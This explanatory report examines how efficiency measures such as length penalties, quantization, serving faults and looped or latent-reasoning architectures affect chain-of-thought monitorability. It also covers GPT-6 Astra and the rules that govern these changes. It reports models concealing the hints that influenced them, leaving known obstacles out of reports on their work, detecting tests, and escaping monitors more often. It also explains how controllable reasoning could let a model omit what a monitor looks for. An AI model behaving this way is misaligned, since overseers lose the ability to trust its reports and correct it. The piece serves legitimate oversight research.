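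A student can also pick up traits that nobody can see in its training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write only lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Harmful tendencies could pass to a student in the same way. The effect appeared only when teacher and student had started from the same model or closely matched ones, as is common when a company distils its own products.

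### Training for shorter reasoning

Developers can shorten a model's chain of thought by asking for brevity in the prompt, offering users a low-effort setting, or training the model to write less. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) warn that a shorter chain of thought may mean only that the model stopped sooner, not that it reasoned more efficiently.

Training for brevity usually involves a length penalty. The model writes several answers to each question, and a scoring rule rewards the ones that are both correct and short. Luc Feron and a co-author used this rule in a blog post, *Side effects of length penalty in RL*:

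R = A × (1 − α × s(z))

Here R is the reward, and A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The number z measures how much longer the answer is than the average correct answer, in standard deviations. The function s(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns z into a number between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.4, a correct answer of average length earns 0.80, one a standard deviation shorter earns 0.89, and one a standard deviation longer earns 0.71. Training therefore favours leaving out any text the model doesn't need to get the answer right, including text that would help an overseer.

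Researchers disagree about whether models trained with a length penalty hide more of what influences their answers. A common experiment adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor prefers answer D. If the model switches to D, researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) found that models trained with a length penalty mentioned the hint less often.

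Feron and his co-author found the opposite of Arora and Zanette's result in three small models. With a stronger penalty, models that followed the hint more often disclosed that they had relied on it. The results differ mainly because the two studies measured disclosure differently. Arora and Zanette searched for words such as "professor", while Feron and his co-author counted only reasoning in which the answer depended on the hint. When Feron and his co-author used the word search instead, they largely reproduced Arora and Zanette's result.

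The stricter measure is better for judging honesty, because a model can mention the professor, write that it will think independently and then copy the answer anyway. But a mention alone could still alert an overseer, so the earlier finding remains a concern. Neither experiment involved a model trying to do harm.

The blog post also reports a more ordinary side effect. Given a long text with one spelling mistake, the original Qwen3-4B counted the errors correctly in 94 percent of attempts, usually by checking every word. After training with a length penalty, it was correct in 84 percent. In half of its failures, it had checked whole paragraphs at a time and found nothing wrong. Telling it to work step by step restored the more careful method.

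### Measuring monitorability, and paying for it

In December 2025, OpenAI published a way to measure what overseers lose. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, had one AI model monitor another in 13 types of test. In some, the monitored model faced an impossible coding task, so it could pass only by cheating. The score is

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

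The score is the true positive rate, which is the share of cases with the behaviour in question that the monitor catches, multiplied by the true negative rate, which is the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90 percent and clears 95 percent scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. One that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because if a model cheats in 1 percent of cases, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99 percent accurate, though it scores 0 × 1 = 0.

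The researchers found that scores generally rose with the length of the chain of thought. A monitor that read only the reasoning did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers. In the two large training runs they followed, monitorability rose early, then dipped noticeably midway through the run for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. These changes largely tracked the amount of reasoning the models wrote. The paper lists length penalties among the things that could reduce monitorability in future.

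Companies can buy some monitorability back. A small model that reasons at length can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor. Suppose the large model has 100 billion weights and writes 1,000 tokens, while the small one has 20 billion and writes 8,000. (These numbers are invented.) At two operations per weight per token, the computing is

- large model: 2 × 100 billion × 1,000 = 200 trillion operations
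- small model: 2 × 20 billion × 8,000 = 320 trillion operations

The small model costs 60 percent more to run. OpenAI calls this extra cost a "monitorability tax" in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), and uses the same term for the small loss of ability that comes with the switch. The evidence for the trade-off is limited because OpenAI trained each model only once. OpenAI also didn't count the user's extra waiting time.

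A cheaper option is to question the model afterwards, because the company then pays for extra tokens only when it wants a closer look. Asking the model whether it had used a hint or done anything "sketchy", then reading its reasoning about the question, improved monitorability, especially when the first chain of thought was short.

OpenAI concluded from its two training runs that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale used at the time. That finding is a poor guide to newer systems, because nine months later the company reported a substantial decrease for GPT-6 Astra. That model's looped architecture can move reasoning out of the text altogether.

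### A fault in the serving software

A company can also cut costs without changing the model, by speeding up the software that serves it. This software spreads the work across many chips, groups users' requests into batches and picks each token from the model's list of probabilities. When it runs faster, the same chips can serve more people.

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains how three overlapping faults degraded answers from Claude models in August and early September 2025. One fault sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but after a routine load-balancing change it affected 16 percent in the worst hour.

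The other two faults involved changes to performance or token selection. The first occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The second involved a shortcut that finds the most probable tokens without sorting the whole list. An update exposed a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and the shortcut then returned wrong results for some batch sizes and settings. Anthropic switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

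Anthropic's ordinary evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults appeared. The company promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

The postmortem covers answer quality and doesn't report any change in refusals or honesty. But a wrong token at the start of a reply could plausibly turn a refusal into compliance, and the evaluations that missed garbled text might have missed such a change too.

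### What would a test before release catch?

The table ranks the methods by how likely a developer is to detect their effects by running ability benchmarks and a few hundred harmful requests on a model shortly before release, with the most likely first. The order is a judgment based on the evidence above.

| Method | What the test would probably reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Most changes, because developers normally test a student as a new model | Inherited traits that no benchmark covers |
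| Pruning | Heavy damage, which usually lowers ability scores too | Loss of refusals, if the developer tests only ability |
| Quantization | Changes in refusals, if the developer tests the exact copy that people will use | Any change in copies that someone makes later |
| Training for shorter reasoning | Loss of accuracy, and perhaps changes in refusals | Loss of monitorability |
| Faster serving software | Faults already present in the software used for the test | Faults that arrive later or affect only some requests |

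Quantization would rank higher if the people who compress a model always tested the result. Third parties often make 4-bit copies with a single command, and Kaya writes that people usually check only capability. Even a careful tester needs many prompts, because a few changed answers reveal very little about the overall rate. With Kaya's 8-bit copies, the AI judge's verdict changed on 3 to 10 percent of individual prompts while the overall rate stayed about the same.

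A developer that shortens a model's reasoning would have to add a different kind of test, to measure how well a monitor can predict the model's behaviour before and after the change. Tests before release cannot find a serving fault that appears a month later. Finding one requires repeated checks of both refusals and answer quality on the live system.

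## What happens to oversight when a model does more of its reasoning outside readable text?

When a model does more of its reasoning without writing it out, a monitor that reads its chain of thought has less evidence. The best-documented case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra writes out less of its reasoning than its predecessor did, and the text reveals less about its behaviour. News reports attributed this to a design that sends data through the same layers several times. OpenAI's later research suggests that some design changes can contribute, but so can improvements that every developer wants, such as better text prediction. In small models, researchers recovered much of the lost evidence on some tasks by examining the models' internal numbers.

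### Running the same layers more than once

A conventional language model passes each token through its layers once. With recurrent depth, also called looping, the data go through some of the layers several times before the model writes its next token. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives an example with four layers, in which the middle two run three times:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

That makes eight steps, so the model has a depth of eight although it stores only four layers.

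Looping saves stored weights, and therefore memory, compared with a model that reaches the same depth with separate layers. It doesn't save computing per token. Suppose each layer has 1 billion weights, each weight takes two bytes, and the model does two operations per weight:

| | Four layers, run once | Four layers, middle two run three times | Eight separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 4 | 8 | 8 |
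| Memory for weights | 8 GB | 8 GB | 16 GB |
| Operations per token | 8 billion | 16 billion | 16 billion |
| Cache entries per token | 4 | 8 | 8 |

The last row refers to the KV cache, a record of earlier tokens that the model uses to generate text. Each pass through a layer needs its own entry, so looping saves nothing there either.

Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open looped model described by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, follows this pattern. It runs 22 layers twice. About a quarter of its 3 billion weights convert tokens to numbers and back, which leaves about 2.25 billion in the layers. With 44 separate layers, it would need 0.75 + 4.5 = 5.25 billion weights, so looping cuts the total by about 43 percent. Its developers also tried three passes, but the small gain didn't justify the extra computing. Sharing one cache between both passes halved the cache's size but made the model worse.

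Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, reports studies in which looped models matched conventional ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing. That can't be true of the comparison in the table, but it might be true of others. Some looped models learn to give easy tokens fewer passes, and a deeper model might also need to write less. If a four-layer model solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, the looped version, which uses twice as much computing per token, saves computing only if it needs fewer than 500. Saving computing this way leaves an overseer with less text to read.

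It is therefore unclear whether looping in a given model is a cost-driven choice, though the effect on oversight is the same either way. A developer might want a cheaper model, or a more capable one that fits in the same memory. Kahn mentions that a developer might also want to hide part of a model's reasoning to make it harder for rivals to copy the model through distillation.

### Replacing the text with vectors

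In latent reasoning, a model replaces written steps with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. It feeds the vector from its last layer back into the first layer as the next input, whereas a conventional model feeds in the token it has just written.

A vector can carry far more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 131,072 conveys at most 17 bits (2¹⁷ = 131,072), while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits. People can read the token, but they have no dictionary for translating the vector into words.

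Latent reasoning reduces the number of written tokens, usually with some loss of ability. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared versions of a model with 1 billion weights on school mathematics problems. The version that wrote out its steps got 62 percent right, two versions that reasoned in vectors got about 56 percent, and a version that answered immediately got 26 percent.

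A looped model still writes a token after each full pass through its layers, and it can write a chain of thought. Kahn's article obscures this by describing the final answer as a looped model's only readable output. Astra writes chains of thought, though some are very short.

Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons why developers don't yet loop a model until it has finished thinking. First, extra passes use computing power that could go toward more written steps, so beyond some point they are a poor use of it. Second, models learn from human writing how to work through a problem in words, and there is no similar body of text to teach them how to do it in vectors. Better training methods could remove the second obstacle.

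### Opaque serial depth

In 2026, Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation a model can do without writing readable text. Each step in the chain needs the result of the one before, so calculations that run in parallel don't make it longer.

The measure follows from Korbak and colleagues' argument that a transformer's structure forces long reasoning to pass through the text. Suppose a plan takes 1,000 consecutive layer steps to work out. A model with 100 layers needs ten passes, so it has to write down intermediate results at least nine times. A model with 200 layers needs five passes and has to write them down only four times. Real models don't divide their work so neatly, but greater depth leaves a monitor fewer intermediate results to read.

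Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, has published a version of the measure with more exact rules on which text counts as readable. The rules are fairly permissive, because a chain of thought still counts even if ordinary further training has made it illegible in practice. For a standard transformer it gives the approximate formula

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ h + log₂ s + 17)

where L is the number of layers, h is the length of the vectors that pass between them, and s is the number of tokens the model can take in. (Both logarithms are rounded up.) The bracket is there because a single layer contains many small steps, such as adding up long lists of numbers in pairs. Take a model with 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and room for 131,072 tokens. The bracket is 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, which gives

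- with a written chain of thought: 100 × 86 = 8,600
- with every layer run twice: 2 × 8,600 = 17,200
- with 1,000 steps of latent reasoning: 1,000 × 8,600 = 8.6 million

A model with a modest loop is much closer to a conventional model than to one that uses latent reasoning. But doubling depth by looping is still a large increase by historical standards, and Redwood estimates that it equals years of ordinary growth. Among open models with a written chain of thought, Redwood found none above 17,000, and the depth of open models has grown little in recent years.

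A developer can calculate opaque serial depth from a design before training begins, when the design is still cheap to change. But it doesn't measure how a model uses its text. A length penalty that cuts a chain of thought to a few words leaves opaque serial depth unchanged. Redwood attributes the high figure for one open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to a flaw in the definition, which counts long sequences of trivial calculations. It takes the high figure for another, Kimi-K3, more seriously. That model replaces some of the usual attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, which carry a running memory from token to token and are more efficient on long texts. An efficiency change can therefore raise opaque serial depth without adding a loop.

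### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

At the start of September, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth. Kahn quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as writing that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless". He noted that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

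Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on 2 September. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes him as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He wrote that the depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also expected that chains of thought could become harder to monitor, for reasons that did not depend on architecture.

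Mills (2026) writes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI disputed The Information's report. Yet Kahn writes that Pachocki and several colleagues described limiting their use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Raschka thought looping was highly likely but noted that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it. The factor of two doesn't prove that the model uses looping, since a model could also reach that depth with more ordinary layers.

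Astral Codex Ten explains the argument behind Pachocki's figure. Developers have been adding layers for years, from 48 in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3, and nobody treated this as a threat to oversight. A loop that adds as much depth as a few dozen extra layers should therefore cause the same concern as those layers would. This argument is sound up to a point, because depth matters much more than how a developer achieves it. But OpenAI never published the depth of GPT-4, so outsiders can't use the factor to calculate an actual depth. And if Astra is near the top of the range, Redwood's history of open models suggests that the increase is large.

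OpenAI released Astra the next day. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company stated that the model's monitorability had decreased compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor. The details are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI repeated the tests that Guan and colleagues had developed and scored them in the same way. It gave the monitor three different views of the model's work:

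| What the monitor saw | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths of output |

Astra did better in the middle row partly because, in two types of test, its final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. In some other tests, the apparent gain came from the monitor's mistakes about GPT-5.6 Sol.

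Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. Some chains were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in three types of test but remained in two others. One of those two added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion swayed Astra's answers, but the chain of thought contained a reason that looked independent of it.

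Because shorter reasoning is harder to monitor, the price of computing directly affects oversight. Users can choose how much effort Astra puts into reasoning, and at the medium setting its reasoning chains were much shorter than its predecessor's. Somebody who picks a lower setting to save money or time also gets a model that is harder to monitor. Paying for longer reasoning recovers part of the loss, and this extra cost is called a monitorability tax.

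Astra can also do far more without a chain of thought than earlier models could. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, wrote that it seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". Evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the longest tasks it can do this way may have grown about tenfold, measured by the time a person would need.

OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its chain of thought. It gave its models ordinary exam questions with an added instruction, such as to reason only in lowercase letters. Astra complied in 60.9 percent of chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 percent. A model that can control its written reasoning could in principle leave out whatever a monitor is looking for.

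### Why OpenAI released it, and what critics feared

OpenAI defended releasing Astra by arguing that it behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it was harder to monitor. The company had both models redo 54,218 coding tasks taken from its employees' work. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's.

A weakness of this comparison is that the monitor relied on the chain of thought to detect misbehaviour. If Astra's text reveals less, some of the drop from 73 to 34 could reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Other evidence doesn't depend on the text in this way. In simulated office work, OpenAI counted harmful outcomes such as unauthorised payments and leaked data in 3.4 percent of Astra's runs and 18.8 percent of its predecessor's. But references to possibly being in a test were also more common in Astra's text than in the older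 model's, so Astra's good behaviour may not carry over fully to real use.

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about the models that would follow it. They feared that OpenAI had made looping respectable and that competitors would extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and asked him to lead work on an industry standard. The fear is reasonable given Redwood's figures, because moving from two passes to ten requires no new kind of architecture. The only obstacles are training difficulties and the cost of computing.

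OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in November. Its system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports similar results for the two models on most alignment tests. But the new model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and it more often left known obstacles out of reports on its work. In some tests, GPT-6 Astra escaped monitors more often than its predecessor had, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so more often still.

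### OpenAI's study of 10 November

In a later OpenAI paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and 14 co-authors examined four possible influences: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

The researchers did not measure these influences on monitorability itself. They used two proxies. One was what a model can do without a chain of thought, since a monitor of the text has nothing to read when a model needs no text. The other was controllability. They found that

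- lower perplexity after pretraining improved reasoning without a chain of thought
- some changes of architecture also improved it
- reinforcement learning could increase controllability
- model-generated training data could increase controllability too.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

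A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. If that probability rises to 1 in 3, its perplexity falls to 3.

The link with unwritten reasoning makes sense because human text often states a result without the working, as when a textbook prints a sum and then its answer. To predict the answer, a model has to calculate it in a single pass through its layers. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation and wants every leading developer to publish its figures, as OpenAI has done.

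This is the most important result for anyone considering restrictions on looped designs. Some of the decline comes from lowering perplexity, which is close to the whole aim of pretraining, so a rule against looping would not prevent that part of the decline.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had little ability to control their chains of thought, and that this ability fell quickly with more training after pretraining. In Astra, however, it rose during reinforcement learning. A developer that relied on the March result as a general rule would have expected it to fall.

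The authors call both proxies imperfect. According to Inc. Russia, in some tests models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at avoiding detection. Even so, the authors conclude that the proxies together indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

### Did the architecture cause the decline?

In September, OpenAI was "quite confident" that architectural changes did not explain the jump in Astra's controllability. This does not rule out architecture as a contributor to the loss of monitorability, because the statement covers only one of the two proxies and the November study connects architecture with the other.

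The two statements are therefore compatible. The study ties controllability to reinforcement learning and model-generated data, which fits what OpenAI said in September. The result on perplexity supports Pachocki's prediction of 2 September that monitoring would become harder even without new architectures. However, the stronger claim that architecture is irrelevant does not hold.

OpenAI found that Astra's controllability had risen together with its ability to work without a chain of thought. If the architecture improved that ability, it might also have indirectly increased controllability, but the correlation doesn't prove it.

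Redwood thinks the cause of Astra's decline is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. That seems fair. If OpenAI did use looping, it probably added to a decline that better pretraining would have caused anyway. To measure how much looping contributed, someone would have to train two models that differed only in the loop and run the same monitors on both.

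### Reading the internals, or repairing the text

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether overseers can monitor a model without reading its reasoning. They used four versions of the same small Llama model: one that answered at once, one that wrote out its steps, and two that reasoned in vectors (CODI and SIM-CoT). As in the studies of length penalties, the researchers added hints to questions and checked whether the model switched its answer. Here the hint was a user's suggestion of the correct answer. They first trained all four versions to follow hints more often, so there would be enough cases to detect.

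One kind of monitor read the model's written output, which for three of the versions was only the answer. Another was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numbers. The scores below come from question sets that neither monitor had seen in training. Each score is the chance that the monitor rates a random case of hint-following as more suspicious than a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

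| How the model reasoned | Mathematics: text | Mathematics: probe | Social questions: text | Social questions: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered at once | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Wrote out its steps | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| In vectors (CODI) | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| In vectors (SIM-CoT) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The researchers conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the internals than on whether the model wrote out its reasoning. The results fit this conclusion, since the columns differ more than most of the rows. Written steps helped in mathematics because when a model followed a hint, its answer often contradicted its written working. On the main mathematics set, the final answer disagreed with the last calculation in 79 percent of hint-following cases and 4 percent of the others. On everyday questions, a model could write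 plausible support for almost any answer, so its text revealed less about whether it had followed a hint.

The last row shows why relying on probes is risky. The probe for SIM-CoT scored about 0.78 on questions like those in its training data, but did barely better than guessing on social questions. An overseer who trained a probe on familiar cases might not notice that it fails on new ones.

The study also provides little direct evidence about Astra. It used short problems and a single model, which had 1 billion weights and was not looped, and the researchers had trained in the habit they studied. Astra's tasks can involve thousands of steps, and a harmless hint is very different from deliberate misconduct.

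Relying on probes would also change who can oversee a model. Anyone given a chain of thought can read it, but running a probe requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Even the chain of thought can be hard to get. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception before its release, had three days with the model and could see its chain of thought on two of them.

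Developers may be able to make the text more informative again. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's output:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is a reader's uncertainty about the output Y, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty left after reading the chain of thought C. If two outputs are equally likely, H(Y) is 1 bit. If reading C makes the reader 90 percent sure of one of them, about 0.47 bits remain, so C has supplied about 0.53 bits. The method doesn't train the model against a monitor. Such training could teach the model to write text that merely satisfies the monitor.

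The researchers tried this training on three models whose chains of thought had become less monitorable, one of which had been trained to compress its reasoning. Monitorability improved in all three. A developer that had shortened a model's reasoning to save money could therefore try the training to recover some of the lost monitorability. It might also work on a looped model that still writes a chain of thought, but not on a model that reasons entirely in vectors, because there would be no text to improve.

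## What review do AI developers and laws require for efficiency changes?

AI companies and governments mostly call for a new safety assessment when a model becomes more capable or when a company releases a new model. Under the company frameworks, a change that only makes a model cheaper to run would seldom trigger an assessment. The European rules come closest to covering such a change, because a company must consider a model's architecture before it can claim lighter treatment. None of the European, Californian or New York rules requires a regulator's approval before release.

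A hypothetical case helps to compare them. A developer changes how its leading model runs, which cuts the cost of each answer by 30 percent. Scores on ability tests stay the same, but monitorability falls from 0.85 to 0.70 on the 0-to-1 scale OpenAI uses.

### What triggers a review inside the companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. OpenAI gives four examples:

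- a frontier model that it plans to release
- an agent that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only employees use it
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as releasing its weights, that makes the earlier safety reports inapplicable
- an update or distilled model with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

According to a footnote, if a model stayed below OpenAI's "High" threshold, versions that the company distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from it ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. That makes sense if the worry is that a model might help someone build a weapon, since compression rarely makes a model more capable. But quantization can weaken refusals without increasing capability, and the footnote makes no exception for that.

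For models above the High threshold, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards work. It can argue, for example, that the model refuses harmful requests even when users try to get around its training. A compressed copy that refused less often would undermine that argument, but it is debatable whether fewer refusals would count as a change in how people can use the model. In ambiguous cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework applies.

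The hypothetical change adds no capability, so it probably wouldn't trigger a review under this framework. If it did, the advisory group could recommend against deployment, but OpenAI's leadership would make the decision, overseen by a board committee. The framework may soon change, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting it (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

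Anthropic's main document is a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers all of the company's public models and some internal ones. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company must also publish a discussion whenever it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those in the last report. Version 3.0 doesn't define the phrase. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.3, which took effect in May, refined the approach to these updates between reports.

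Earlier versions of the policy had a numerical trigger for the next assessment, a fourfold increase in "effective compute". This measure counts better algorithms as well as computing power, so training a model more efficiently brought the next assessment closer, but finding a cheaper way to run it did not.

Another part of Anthropic's policy seems more useful for cost-driven changes. Each Risk Report describes the company's protections, and Anthropic commits to either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy changes. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. If a report relied on reading chains of thought, the fall from 0.85 to 0.70 would weaken a protection it described, even though nobody had changed the monitor. Anthropic would then have a reason to examine the cost-saving change, but the public might not hear about it until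 the next report, up to six months later.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve a report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside review only for a heavily redacted report on a "highly capable" model, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a very high bar. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review.

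Anthropic used the same capability trigger for its alignment audits, which test a model for tendencies such as deception. *Previous goals* (2026) includes a commitment to audit any significantly more capable model before public release. For internal models, the Responsible Scaling Officer could, and usually would, allow temporary use before the audit was finished. Anthropic retired the goal in October 2026 while it reconsidered its alignment goals, though it still reports alignment results for the models it assesses.

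The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a frontier model. Later versions of that model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. A version that performs equally well at a lower price would not need one. Governance bodies inside Google approve the response when a model reaches a dangerous capability level.

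METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing of evaluations as a feature that company policies share, with tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. More frequent tests would not necessarily catch the hypothetical change, because a company could run its capability tests every week and see no difference in the scores.

### Three sets of legal rules

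The table shows the position in late 2026. The computing thresholds refer to the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
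| What calls for new documents | A new model, or grounds to think that the earlier risk judgment no longer holds | A new or "substantially modified" model | Largely follows California |
| Approval before release | No | No | No |
| Enforcement | The European Commission can fine a company and restrict or recall a model | The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation | The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

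Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements some other way. Signatories send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office by the time a model reaches the market. According to TNW, the report must include five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and OpenAI has signed the whole code. The samples would reveal little about reasoning that a model never wrote down. But signatories are also asked to describe in general terms the model's architecture and how it differs from their earlier models, so the AI Office should learn about a change such as looping.

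OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how the company applies these rules. OpenAI will update a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined". The framework's examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a riskier use of the model, and a serious incident. Loss of monitorability is not listed but could still qualify. If the original report had argued that the model was safe partly because monitors could read its reasoning, the invented change would weaken that argument. If the report had relied on other safeguards, the same change might require no update.

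OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will not consider an update necessary if

- the model's capabilities haven't materially changed
- it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

The first exception alone would exempt the invented change from the six-monthly update. The third is stricter. Under the code, the reference model must normally have gone through a full assessment. The new model must not create materially different risks or score higher on quick capability tests. It must also have no known differences from the reference model in architecture, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk. If a model qualifies, its developer can skip some of the work, such as independent external evaluation.

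A quantized copy would easily pass the capability test. Only the condition about known differences would lead a developer to consider refusals and monitorability. That condition is weak because a developer that never measured the quantized copy's monitorability could honestly report that it knew of no difference.

OpenAI has written that it "may" run lighter evaluations "from time to time" when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. An efficiency update could count as an updated model, but OpenAI hasn't promised to run these evaluations for every update.

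California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires these larger companies to explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report.

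OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its official framework under this law, doesn't contain the phrase "substantially modified". The nearest passage is the one about lighter evaluations. The law also lets the attorney general penalise a large company for breaking its own framework, so a company that sets itself a precise test for modifications takes on a duty that the state can enforce and that is much easier to break than a vague one.

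The same document gives monitorability a formal role in one place, where OpenAI sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers. A model in the second tier can reliably evade detection, including by chain-of-thought monitors. In the third, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory. The tiers also concern models that can evade a monitor, so it is unclear whether a model would move up a tier if its developer shortened its reasoning to save money.

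New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 was unusual because it named a cost-saving technique, distillation. It covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation computing cost more than $5 million.

### Efficient training and the legal thresholds

Rules based on computing have an odd effect on efficiency. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is

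C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is three times the two operations per weight per token that running a model takes. A model with 500 billion weights and 40 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

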